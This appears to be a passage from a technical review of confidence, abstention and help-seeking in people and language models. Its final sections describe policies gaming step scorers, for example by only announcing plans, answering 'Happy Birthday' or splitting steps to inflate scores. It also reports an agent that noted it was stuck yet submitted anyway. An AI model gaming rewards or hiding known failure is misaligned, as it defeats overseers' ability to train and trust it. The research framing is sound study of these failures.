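Metcalfe and Wiebe conclude that the idea of privileged access was "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". They note that Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had found the same when students tried to recall answers to general-knowledge questions. Ashuach and colleagues' probes had a small advantage on a model's own factual recall, so people don't set a high standard for models here.

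The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the outsider needs to have seen many other people attempt the same problems. A scorer trained on outcomes has no such record for a new problem, so it has to estimate difficulty from the text.

### Feelings about a finished answer

People can't predict when they will have an insight, but they seem to do better once they have an answer to judge. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) report that a feeling of insight predicts that a solution is correct, even when the person hasn't consciously checked it.

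People can feel uneasy about a wrong answer and still give it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) measured unease with a questionnaire and found it in people who gave the wrong answer. These people were monitoring their reasoning to some extent, but that hadn't led them to correct the answer.

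Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson use the term "meta-reasoning" for how people monitor and control their own reasoning. In Thompson's experiments, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. When the first answer feels right, they spend less time reconsidering and seldom change it. The feeling depends heavily on how quickly the answer came, and speed is a poor guide to correctness on puzzles designed to bring a wrong answer to mind quickly.

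Ackerman found that people tend to be least confident in the answers that take them longest. She attributes this to people lowering the confidence they require as time passes. If they kept a fixed standard, they would answer once their confidence reached, say, 80%, however long that took. The stopping rule in *Conformal Thinking* becomes stricter with time, so that system would abandon a problem at a point where a person may settle for a weak answer.

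### Overconfidence on hard problems

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and are often underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Park, Greenewald and colleagues found a similar pattern in an uncorrected process reward model, which overestimated success far more on the harder AIME problems than on MATH500 for most policies.

Part of the effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose someone states 70% confidence on every question. They are overconfident by 20 points on a set where they get 50% right and underconfident by 20 points on a set where they get 90% right, even if they have no special bias about hard questions. The same pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy, whether the confidence comes from a person or a scorer.

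Metcalfe and Wiebe's students overestimated themselves on both kinds of problem.

| | Insight problems | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 59% | 73% |
| Actual success | 34% | 55% |
| Overestimate | 25 points | 18 points |
| Predicted failures as a share of actual failures | 62% | 60% |

The overestimate, measured in points, was larger on the harder problems, but the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. The difference also depends on the scale, as Metcalfe and Wiebe warn. Students expected about 60% of the failures they went on to have on either kind of problem (last row), so by that measure they were no more overconfident on the harder ones.

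For a decision to release an answer, the gap in points matters more, because the decision compares a stated probability with a cut-off.

### Where confidence comes from

The feeling of knowing is the sense that an answer is in memory although it won't come. Koriat (1993) argues that people base this feeling on what comes to mind when they try to retrieve the answer, not on direct access to whether it is stored. Someone trying to remember a composer's name might recall that it starts with B and that he was German. In Koriat's account, the feeling is stronger when more of these details come to mind and when they come more easily.

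The fragments that come to mind may be wrong, and the person can't tell. The feeling of knowing is usually accurate anyway, because most of what people recall about something they have learned is correct. When a question brings up a lot of wrong information, the feeling should be strong but misleading.

Fluency, the ease with which a thought comes, is another such cue. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, it often accompanies correct memories and perceptions, but in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of correctness. The cue can also depend on when people make the judgement. Nelson and Narens suggest that people who judge their learning immediately after studying an item may only be noticing that it is still in short-term memory. In their preliminary results, a brief delay made these judgements more accurate.

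A learned step value can fail in the same way. Suppose confident, tidy working leads to a right answer 90% of the time on the training problems. A scorer that learns this cue will give such working 0.9 and be well calibrated on those problems. If such working leads to a right answer only 30% of the time on harder problems, the scorer will still give it 0.9, and the score alone won't show that the cue has become less reliable. A person at least has a chance to notice repeated failures and trust the feeling less.

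Koriat later proposed that people's confidence comes from how consistently their minds produce the same candidate answer, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025). This is nearly the same as sample agreement in language models, and both can give high confidence to a wrong answer that keeps recurring.

Self-assessment can be useful even when people infer their confidence from cues, but this reliance on cues weakens one argument for preferring a policy's own signals to a scorer's. If people can't directly see whether they are right, a scorer isn't especially flawed because it has to infer correctness from cues. Its usefulness depends on whether those cues stay valid on the questions the system will face.

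### Withholding an answer

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) separates two measures of memory, using the example of a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth and must decide which memories to report. Quantity is the share of everything there was to remember that the person reports correctly. Accuracy is the share of reported items that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people present has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, quantity stays at 60% and accuracy falls to 75%.

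In three earlier experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith compared people who had to answer every question with people who could skip some. Being free to skip raised accuracy by 61–89% when people had to produce the answers themselves and by 15–38% when they chose from a list. Some participants then received a much stronger incentive, earning a bonus for each right answer but losing all their winnings if they volunteered a single wrong one. Their accuracy rose further, with a quarter of them making no mistakes, but they gave fewer right answers.

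Koriat and Goldsmith explain this with a monitor and a threshold. The person estimates the chance that a candidate answer is right (the monitor) and reports the answer if the estimate meets the threshold. A stronger incentive to be accurate raises the threshold. How much the person gains from this depends on how well the monitor separates right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, two people each have 100 candidate answers, 60 of them right, and sort them into high, medium and low confidence.

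| Answers reported | Good monitor: right, wrong | Accuracy | Weak monitor: right, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60, 40 | 60% | 60, 40 | 60% |
| High and medium | 55, 12 | 82% | 44, 28 | 61% |
| High only | 40, 2 | 95% | 24, 14 | 63% |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the good monitor gets its best score, 43, by reporting only its high- and medium-confidence answers. The weak monitor gets its best score, 20, by reporting every answer, because withholding answers would remove more right ones than wrong ones.

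If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the good monitor should report only the high-confidence answers, for a score of 20. The weak monitor loses points at every threshold, however strict, and would do better to report nothing. Even the good monitor scores −65 if it keeps the threshold that suited the milder penalty.

This is the same trade-off as in selective accuracy, but people can also give a more general answer, an option most abstention systems lack. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extend the account to this level of generality, which they call "grain size". A witness who can't give the exact time of an event can say that it was in the afternoon. Their preliminary results suggest that people use this option strategically. A language model with a low value for "1847" might likewise be justified in answering "the 1840s", though a problem that calls for an exact number leaves less room for this.

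### Animals and infants that opt out

Psychologists have also given animals the chance to decline a question. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges whether a patch on a screen is dense or sparse. A right answer earns food and a wrong one brings a delay. A third response skips the trial, sometimes for a small guaranteed reward. Monkeys tend to skip the patches near the boundary between dense and sparse, which they most often get wrong.

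Some researchers think this suggests that the monkey notices its own uncertainty. Others reply that it only needs to learn how much reward to expect from each response to each patch. Suppose skipping earns 0.6 of a full reward. Near the boundary, "dense" and "sparse" each earn a full reward about half the time, so skipping has the highest expected reward. A simple reinforcement learner would learn to skip those patches without representing anything about itself.

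Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by removing what such a learner would need:

- Robert Hampton, in 2001, had monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw the test's options, so nothing on the screen showed how hard it would be. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often when there had been no picture to remember.
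- J. David Smith and colleagues delayed the feedback and mixed it up over several trials, so that a monkey couldn't easily link a reward to a particular patch. Declining still followed difficulty.
- Nate Kornell and colleagues, in 2007, taught monkeys to place a high or low bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. The monkeys carried the betting over to a memory task, and in another task they asked for hints more often when they hadn't yet learned the answer.

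The dispute remains unresolved. Mike Le Pelley showed in 2012 that a simple reinforcement learner could reproduce the skipping even with delayed feedback. A sceptic can also argue that a weak memory is another cue the animal has learned to value. Transfer to a new task is harder to explain this way, because the animal has no history of rewards there, but the sceptic can answer that both tasks shared an internal cue, such as hesitation.

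In 2016, Louise Goupil and colleagues hid a toy and let 20-month-olds point to where it was. Some infants could turn to a parent for help, and they did so more often when they couldn't have known the location. They also pointed more accurately than infants who didn't have this option. The infants who turned to a parent seem to have done so because they were uncertain, but they might simply have found hesitating unpleasant.

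Steyvers and Peters mention that rats wait longer for a reward after decisions that are more likely to be right. The waiting times follow the same pattern as the confidence people report.

The sceptic's account is true of step values by design, because Davidov and colleagues' rule compares a learned value for continuing with a fixed reward for abstaining, just as the simple learner does. This doesn't make the rule less useful. Transfer tests still matter to users because they show whether the signal works on a task it wasn't trained on. Davidov and colleagues' probe transferred from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, while the version of P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic word problems poorly.

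### People and language models on the same measures

Few studies have given people and language models the same questions and compared their confidence. Steyvers and Peters describe one by Cash and colleagues in which both were overconfident and had similar metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), notes that in the same work people adjusted their confidence after a task to reflect how they had done, which the models struggled to do.

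The M-ratio might seem to allow comparisons between separate studies. GPT-5's ratios of 0.83 to 0.87 in Servajean and Servajean's tasks are close to the average of 0.88 among the healthy people in the brain-damage study. But the two results differ in ways that make the similarity hard to interpret:

- The people judged dots at a difficulty that kept them near 65% correct. GPT-5 judged sentences and was right much more often.
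- The method assumes roughly constant difficulty. Sentences vary, so GPT-5 could earn a higher ratio just by giving lower confidence to sentences that anyone would find hard.
- The human average covers wide differences between individuals, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The narrow error range for GPT-5 comes from at least 10,000 trials with a single model.

The control half of metacognition is easier to compare qualitatively between people and models. When Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 required more evidence before giving that answer in all three tasks. The other two models usually did the same, though some of their shifts were small or uncertain. People in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments also became more cautious when errors carried a larger penalty, but the models were only given a description of the risk and had no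 reward at stake.

The M-ratio isn't available for most of what language models do. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that $d'$ requires a choice between two alternatives, which a model answering an open question doesn't make. If a researcher substitutes "correct" and "incorrect" for the two alternatives, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The measure could apply to a verifier that judges each step correct or incorrect, because that is a two-way decision, but it doesn't apply to the policy that writes the steps.

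Cacioli uses a measure from information theory instead:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. For the ten answers in the earlier example, Reporter A would score 0 and Reporter B would score 1, regardless of how large their numbers are. The table gives Cacioli's results for four small models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence.

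| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 |

The most accurate model had the least informative confidence. The four models rank in the same order by how informative their confidence was as by how much their accuracy improved when they abstained on low confidence, though four models are too few to establish a general rule. AUROC also gives this order, because all four models were right about half the time and so had similar uncertainty to remove.

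An error in an earlier version of Cacioli's paper shows how easily faulty grading can distort such comparisons. The grading program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of the answers that human graders accepted for one model and 26% for another. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third among the four models in how informative its confidence was. Phrasing differs even more between people and models than between models, so a study that compares people with models needs grading that works equally well for both.

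Steyvers and Peters note that psychologists usually think human confidence involves a second evaluation, separate from the process that produced the answer, whereas a language model may not make one unless its prompt asks for it. Without one, a token probability is closer to a measure of fluency than to a judgement, and calling it "confidence" can hide this difference. An outside step scorer does make a separate evaluation, but it usually can't revise its confidence after seeing how it performed, as people did in Cash and colleagues' study.

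## When should a low value trigger a request for help?

Davidov and colleagues' abstention rule assigns a fixed reward to abstaining, but a system that asks for help has to calculate the reward for asking from the helper's reliability and fee.

### The escalation threshold

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the rule for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through. Let $p$ be the chance that the small model finishes correctly alone and $q$ the chance that the helper gets the answer right. The helper charges a fee $g$, a wrong answer loses $L$, and the small model's remaining work costs $c$. The expected costs are

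$$\text{help: } g+(1-q)L, \qquad \text{alone: } c+(1-p)L.$$

Help is cheaper when

$$p < q-\frac{g}{L}+\frac{c}{L}.$$

With $q = 0.95$, $g = 4$, $L = 20$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.80. Calling the helper gives an average loss of 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, whatever the small model's chance of success. The table shows what happens when the step value is wrong.

| True chance of success | Step value | Action | Expected cost | Cost of the better option |
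|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | Call the helper | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | Carry on alone | 11 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Call the helper | 5 | 3 |

An error does harm only if it moves the value across the threshold. A value of 0.75 is 0.25 too high but still leads to the right decision, while a value of 0.85 crosses the threshold and more than doubles the expected loss.

Shaikh proves that, at this threshold, the average extra loss is at most $L$ times the average gap between the value and the true chance of success. With $L = 20$, a value of 0.85 and a true chance of 0.50, the limit is 20 × 0.35 = 7, and the actual extra loss is 6. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. Like Agnihotri and Kapoor, Shaikh prefers the Brier score to ECE.

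In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successes. The share of tasks the system handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though its own answers had become less reliable and accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 85.7%.

Like the simple abstention rule, the formula ignores the value of waiting. In Shaikh's simulated 40-step tasks, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the helper 90%. The formula set the first threshold at 0.83, so the system called for help on 62% of the tasks after a single step. A rule that accounted for waiting kept the threshold below 0.1 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. This rule handed over 40% of the tasks, compared with 68% under the formula, and accuracy was 96.0% rather than 93.4%. The simulated signals separated successes from failures within a few steps, so waiting may help less with a real model.

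### A value learned from token probabilities

Shaikh's estimate of success comes from a small classifier trained on attempts marked right or wrong at the end, so it doesn't need step labels. The classifier uses running averages of the entropy, the probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the two most likely tokens.

Shaikh tested this on 257 short Python tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the worker and a 7-billion-parameter one as the helper. The AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 near the start of a solution to 0.76 at the end. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the helper, on average 29% of the way through a solution. Accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone and 80.9% for the larger one.

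Handing over 37% of the tasks at random would have given about 69%, and choosing them perfectly would have given 83%. Using the learned value to choose therefore gained about 5 of the 14 points between them. The system generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because it cut many attempts short. But each token from the larger model takes nearly five times as much computation, so the system used more computation than the token count suggests.

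The helper's reliability also depended on the task. The helper, a larger model, solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. If the step value carries no information about the helper beyond the small model's chance of success, the helper would solve about 60% of tasks with a value of 0.1. Using its overall rate of 81% for $q$ therefore overstates the benefit of help most on the tasks with the lowest values.

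### When confidence does no better than chance

A comparison with random deferral shows how much a signal contributes beyond the benefit of giving some of the work to a better model. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) made this comparison using the video game Doom. Small, fast models chose the next command from a list, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and a slower reasoning model was the helper. Accuracy was agreement with a rule-based player on 600 recorded situations. The signal was the probability each model gave its chosen command. This is not a step value, but the same comparison could test one.

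| Fast model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after deferring 30% | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 0.87 | 59% | 72% | +11 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 |
| doomGemma, trained on the game | 0.86 | 86% | 84% | +3 |

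For a given helper, the gain from deferring was mostly larger for models with higher AUROCs. Among the models not trained on the game, Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate, but deferring their least confident decisions was no better than deferring at random. Calibration was a poor guide to the gain, since the two best-calibrated models in that group had only middling AUROCs.

With doomGemma, choosing which decisions to defer by confidence worked better than choosing at random, but deferral still lowered accuracy. The helper was right 69% of the time and doomGemma 86%, so it was often better to keep doomGemma's decision even when its confidence was low.

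The gain of 15 points is somewhat overstated because Bailo chose the base Laya model using the same questions used to measure it. Choosing the model on half of the games and testing it on the other half gave a gain of 13 points, or 8 with the options in random order.

Laya's confidence mainly reflected the kind of situation. It was high in fights, which Laya handled well, and low when the right move was to head for the exit, which Laya never did. Among situations of the same kind, the AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. A fixed list of situations to defer might have worked nearly as well, but the result suggests that a value can help decide when to defer even if it mostly tracks difficulty.

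None of these gains carried over into live play. The game needed a decision every half second, and in most versions the helper's plan arrived 9 to 29 seconds after the scene it was based on. No version reached the exit in 33 games. When the same signals triggered a fixed instruction to explore instead, the player covered as much of the map as with the helper's plans but died more often. In a fast-changing task, delay is a drawback of asking for help and can also make the helper less reliable.

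### Stopping an agent that will probably fail

A software agent can spend a lot of money on a run that won't pass its final tests. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors to predict such failures from the agent's three most recent actions and their results. The training labels came only from final outcomes. The monitor checks the agent every three steps from step 5 and ends the run if the failure score reaches a threshold. The same prediction could instead trigger a handover to a helper, though *StopLoss* doesn't do this.

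Liang and colleagues took the highest failure score from each successful run and set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of these runs. They then tested it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of software tasks from real projects.

| Test and agent | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
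| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 5% limit didn't hold on Pro. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 40 good runs and 30 failing ones. Stopping 70 runs at random would have caught about 23 failing ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs are part of the reason the limit didn't hold, because each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. When they compared runs that had spent similar amounts, the monitor's AUC was only about 0.56 to 0.62.

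The cost per solved task fell anyway because the monitor was cheap and the runs it stopped were expensive. Suppose stopping saves a share $s$ of the original cost, monitoring adds a share $m$, and the system loses a share $r$ of its good runs. Monitoring then multiplies the cost per solved task by

$$\frac{1-s+m}{1-r},$$

which is below 1 only if $s > m + r$. Claude Opus 5, acting as the monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, had the highest AUC in the study, at 0.747. It saved 16.0% of the original cost but used 44.9% on monitoring and stopped 4.3% of the good runs, so the cost per solved task rose by about 35%.

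This measure does not penalize leaving a task unsolved. A team that needs every task done might prefer to keep the 40 good runs, or to send all 70 stopped runs to a stronger model. Handing over a good run by mistake means paying a fee and accepting some risk of error, but ending the run loses its solution.

### When the problem is missing information

If an answer from the user would raise the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$ and the question costs $a$, the model should ask when

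$$(p'-p)L > a.$$

A step value estimates $p$ but not $p'$. In the invented cases below, a mistake costs 20 and a question costs 2.

| Situation | Chance now | Chance after asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem leaves out the number of boxes | 0.20 | 0.95 | 13 |
| The algebra is too hard for the model | 0.20 | 0.22 | −1.6 |
| The request has two readings, and the model has picked the likelier one | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.8 |

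The ambiguous request has a value above the earlier escalation threshold of 0.80, yet asking about it is still worthwhile.

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, a database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other gaps were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agents could question a simulated human, which supplied the missing fact only if the question concerned one of the gaps. Each agent had three attempts at a task.

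| Model | Database tasks solved: all facts given → had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks solved: all facts given → had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 23.5% |

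These falls are partly due to the test requiring an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four independent gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore a better measure, and it was low for every model on software tasks. All four models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

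Most gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the database tasks. This supports checking during a task, as step values do. However, a success estimate could miss the problem if the agent's work looked sound but rested on a wrong assumption. The GPT models mostly failed this way, by proceeding confidently on false beliefs.

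Claude more often detected the problem without acting on it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control. In 45% of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask for missing information. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. The training didn't require the model to predict its chance of success.

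### Asking at a guaranteed loss

Models can also ask for help when it is certain to lower their score, as You, Jia and colleagues found in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026). Seven open-weight models could answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert incurred a fixed deduction and a penalty for waiting.

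At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 points, even if the expert was right, whereas answering wrongly on its own would have scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. In a wider test of 46 models, at least 16 did so more than half the time at this penalty.

The models requested help more often when their confidence was low, but they largely failed to take the helper into account. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no fee or penalty for waiting, changed their request rate by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Under the escalation rule, the rate should have risen by 42 to 72 points.

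The models could read the stated costs almost perfectly, but chose the better option in only 58.5% to 69.0% of purely numerical examples. Giving them the expected score of each option raised this to at least 83%. On real questions, however, three models were tested with the scores in the prompt, and all three became worse at answering on their own.

Applying the rule outside the model avoided that problem. In a second task, eight models answered trivia questions with Qwen3-32B as the expert. The researchers kept the answers fixed and used the expected-score rule to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices did.

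A single accuracy estimate for each model worked just as well as a separate confidence estimate for each question. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from comparing the costs correctly, and none came from knowing which questions a model would get wrong. The models stated their confidence as percentages, which may have been too crude to help. A learned step value might do better, but it should beat the single accuracy estimate before anyone credits it with the savings.

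### Robots that hand over control

Robots used learned success values to call for human help before language-model agents were common. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to imitate a person and to estimate its chance of completing the task from each position. The estimate gives later successes less weight, so it isn't exactly a success probability. The robot hands over control when the estimate is low or when the position is unfamiliar, which it detects by comparing several copies of its policy.

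The supervisor sets a budget instead of estimating $q$, $g$ and $L$. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help in the riskiest 1% of the positions it has visited, and separately in the least familiar 1%. The person keeps control until the risk has fallen below its median and the robot would choose nearly the same action as the person. This stricter condition for returning control prevents rapid switching between the robot and the person.

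In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with help available. With help available, a version without the check for unfamiliar positions succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and a version without the success estimate succeeded in 18 of 20. Each version had also learned from different human corrections, so these results don't isolate the trigger's effect. But Hoque and colleagues warn that the success estimate is reliable only near positions it was trained on, so it makes sense to check for unfamiliar ones separately.

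Automatic requests also helped the supervisors. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. When the robots asked for help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions, and the people also played a memory game between interventions. When people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions.

A single low value can be misleading for a robot, because a sound attempt may pass through low values while the robot makes contact with an object or adjusts its grip. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use the recent trend instead. If $V_t$ is the current value, $\Delta V$ its change at each step and $\epsilon$ the expected progress per step, the risk is

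$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i\,(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}),$$

where $\gamma$ gives older changes less weight. Suppose the expected progress is 0.05 per step and the value has been stuck at 0.4 for three steps. Ignoring the weights, the risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If the value had risen by 0.05 at each step, the risk would be 0. The factor $1-V_t$ makes the system more tolerant of a stall when the task is nearly complete.

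When the risk is high, an automatic recovery policy takes over first, which leaves fewer cases for people. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 attempts per method, that difference could be due to chance. The study tested the trigger and the recovery policy together, so part of the drop in human control may come from the recovery policy rather than the trigger.

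People aren't perfectly reliable helpers either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of the corrections. A recovery can still succeed after one poor action, but these results don't support setting $q$ close to 1 just because the helper is human.

### What coding agents stop to ask

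Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also involve more decisions the user should make, so Claude could ask more questions even if its chance of success stayed the same.

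The reasons for stopping suggest that this matters. According to Claude's own classification, the most common were:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- requesting missing credentials or access (12%)
- getting approval before an action (11%)

A success probability is a poor trigger for several kinds of help request. An agent may be almost certain that it can delete a database correctly and still need permission to do it. Missing credentials would lower the chance of success, but the agent couldn't tell from the value alone what to request.

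People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases, Claude may have needed to ask first. Comparing its step values just before these interruptions with those at similar points in uninterrupted work would show whether a low value could have prompted it to ask.

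## Does the signal survive further training?

Developers usually keep training a policy after they have fitted a scorer to it, and this can spoil a step value in two ways.

First, the value goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose a policy solves the pens problem from its first line 60% of the time, and a scorer has learned to give that line 0.60. After more training, the policy succeeds 90% of the time, but the scorer still gives 0.60. A system that calls for help when the value is below 0.80 will now call for help it doesn't need. A correct-so-far probability is less affected because the line is as correct as it was before, though the changed policy may write in ways the scorer has never processed.

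The signal can also fail when developers use the value as a reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to write whatever scores well, including text that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Newly graded attempts can update an outdated value, but they protect less well against reward hacking because the policy can still exploit the errors that remain.

### How policies have gamed process rewards

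DeepSeek dropped process reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the project as a case study, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. The first version of the model learned from fixed rules that checked only the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a different learned reward, for helpfulness, and says this could hurt performance on complex reasoning.

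*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) documents a case of a policy gaming step scores. The scorer, trained on human step labels, gave higher scores to lines that announced a plan than to lines that did the mathematics. The usual training method credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, and under this method the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

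Crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onward delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it. The policy eventually replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the scorer rated these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer reads from left to right, so it can't detect that nothing more will follow. A high probability of being correct so far isn't clearly wrong for a greeting, which contains no mathematical mistake, but the probability of success should be near 0 because the policy has finished without giving an answer.

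Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found other ways that policies trick scorers that write out their reasoning before judging. One policy added an unrelated problem that was already solved, and the scorer graded that problem instead. Another exploited a reward that was 40% based on the share of steps judged correct. In the faulty pens solution, one sound step out of three would earn 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13. Splitting the multiplication into eight correct lines would raise this to 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32, even though the answer would still be wrong.

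Gaming can start at very different times. In the table, a training step is one round of training on a batch of attempts.

| Study | Policy | Reward | Training steps before gaming or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sum of step scores | 25 |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Lowest step score | Under 50 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Agreement among 16 answers | 150 |
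| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Lowest step score | 270 |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Lowest step score | Several hundred |

The second and fourth rows share a policy, a way of crediting steps and the human labels used to train their scorers, but gaming took more than five times as long to begin in one as in the other. The agreement reward, which isn't a step value, failed in a similar way when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

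*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows how a scorer can become outdated and be gamed at the same time. As training went on, an agent's process reward kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the scorer had been trained on too few attempts and that the policy had since moved too far from them. A scorer makes larger errors on unfamiliar text, and training then rewards the policy for producing more of the unfamiliar text that the scorer overrates.

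Several remedies have partly worked. Cheng and colleagues added an answer check for a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable. This produced their best policy, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five tests, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone. Rahman and colleagues enforced a strict answer format and based the reward only on the scorer's final verdict. Their policy averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% when they trained on the answer key.

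A third remedy is to train the scorer without labels, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* did. The scorer learned to locate the first error from the probabilities of the language model it was built on. Neither policy in the table gamed this scorer, but a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did, and the paper can't fully explain the difference.

### A calibrated reward during training

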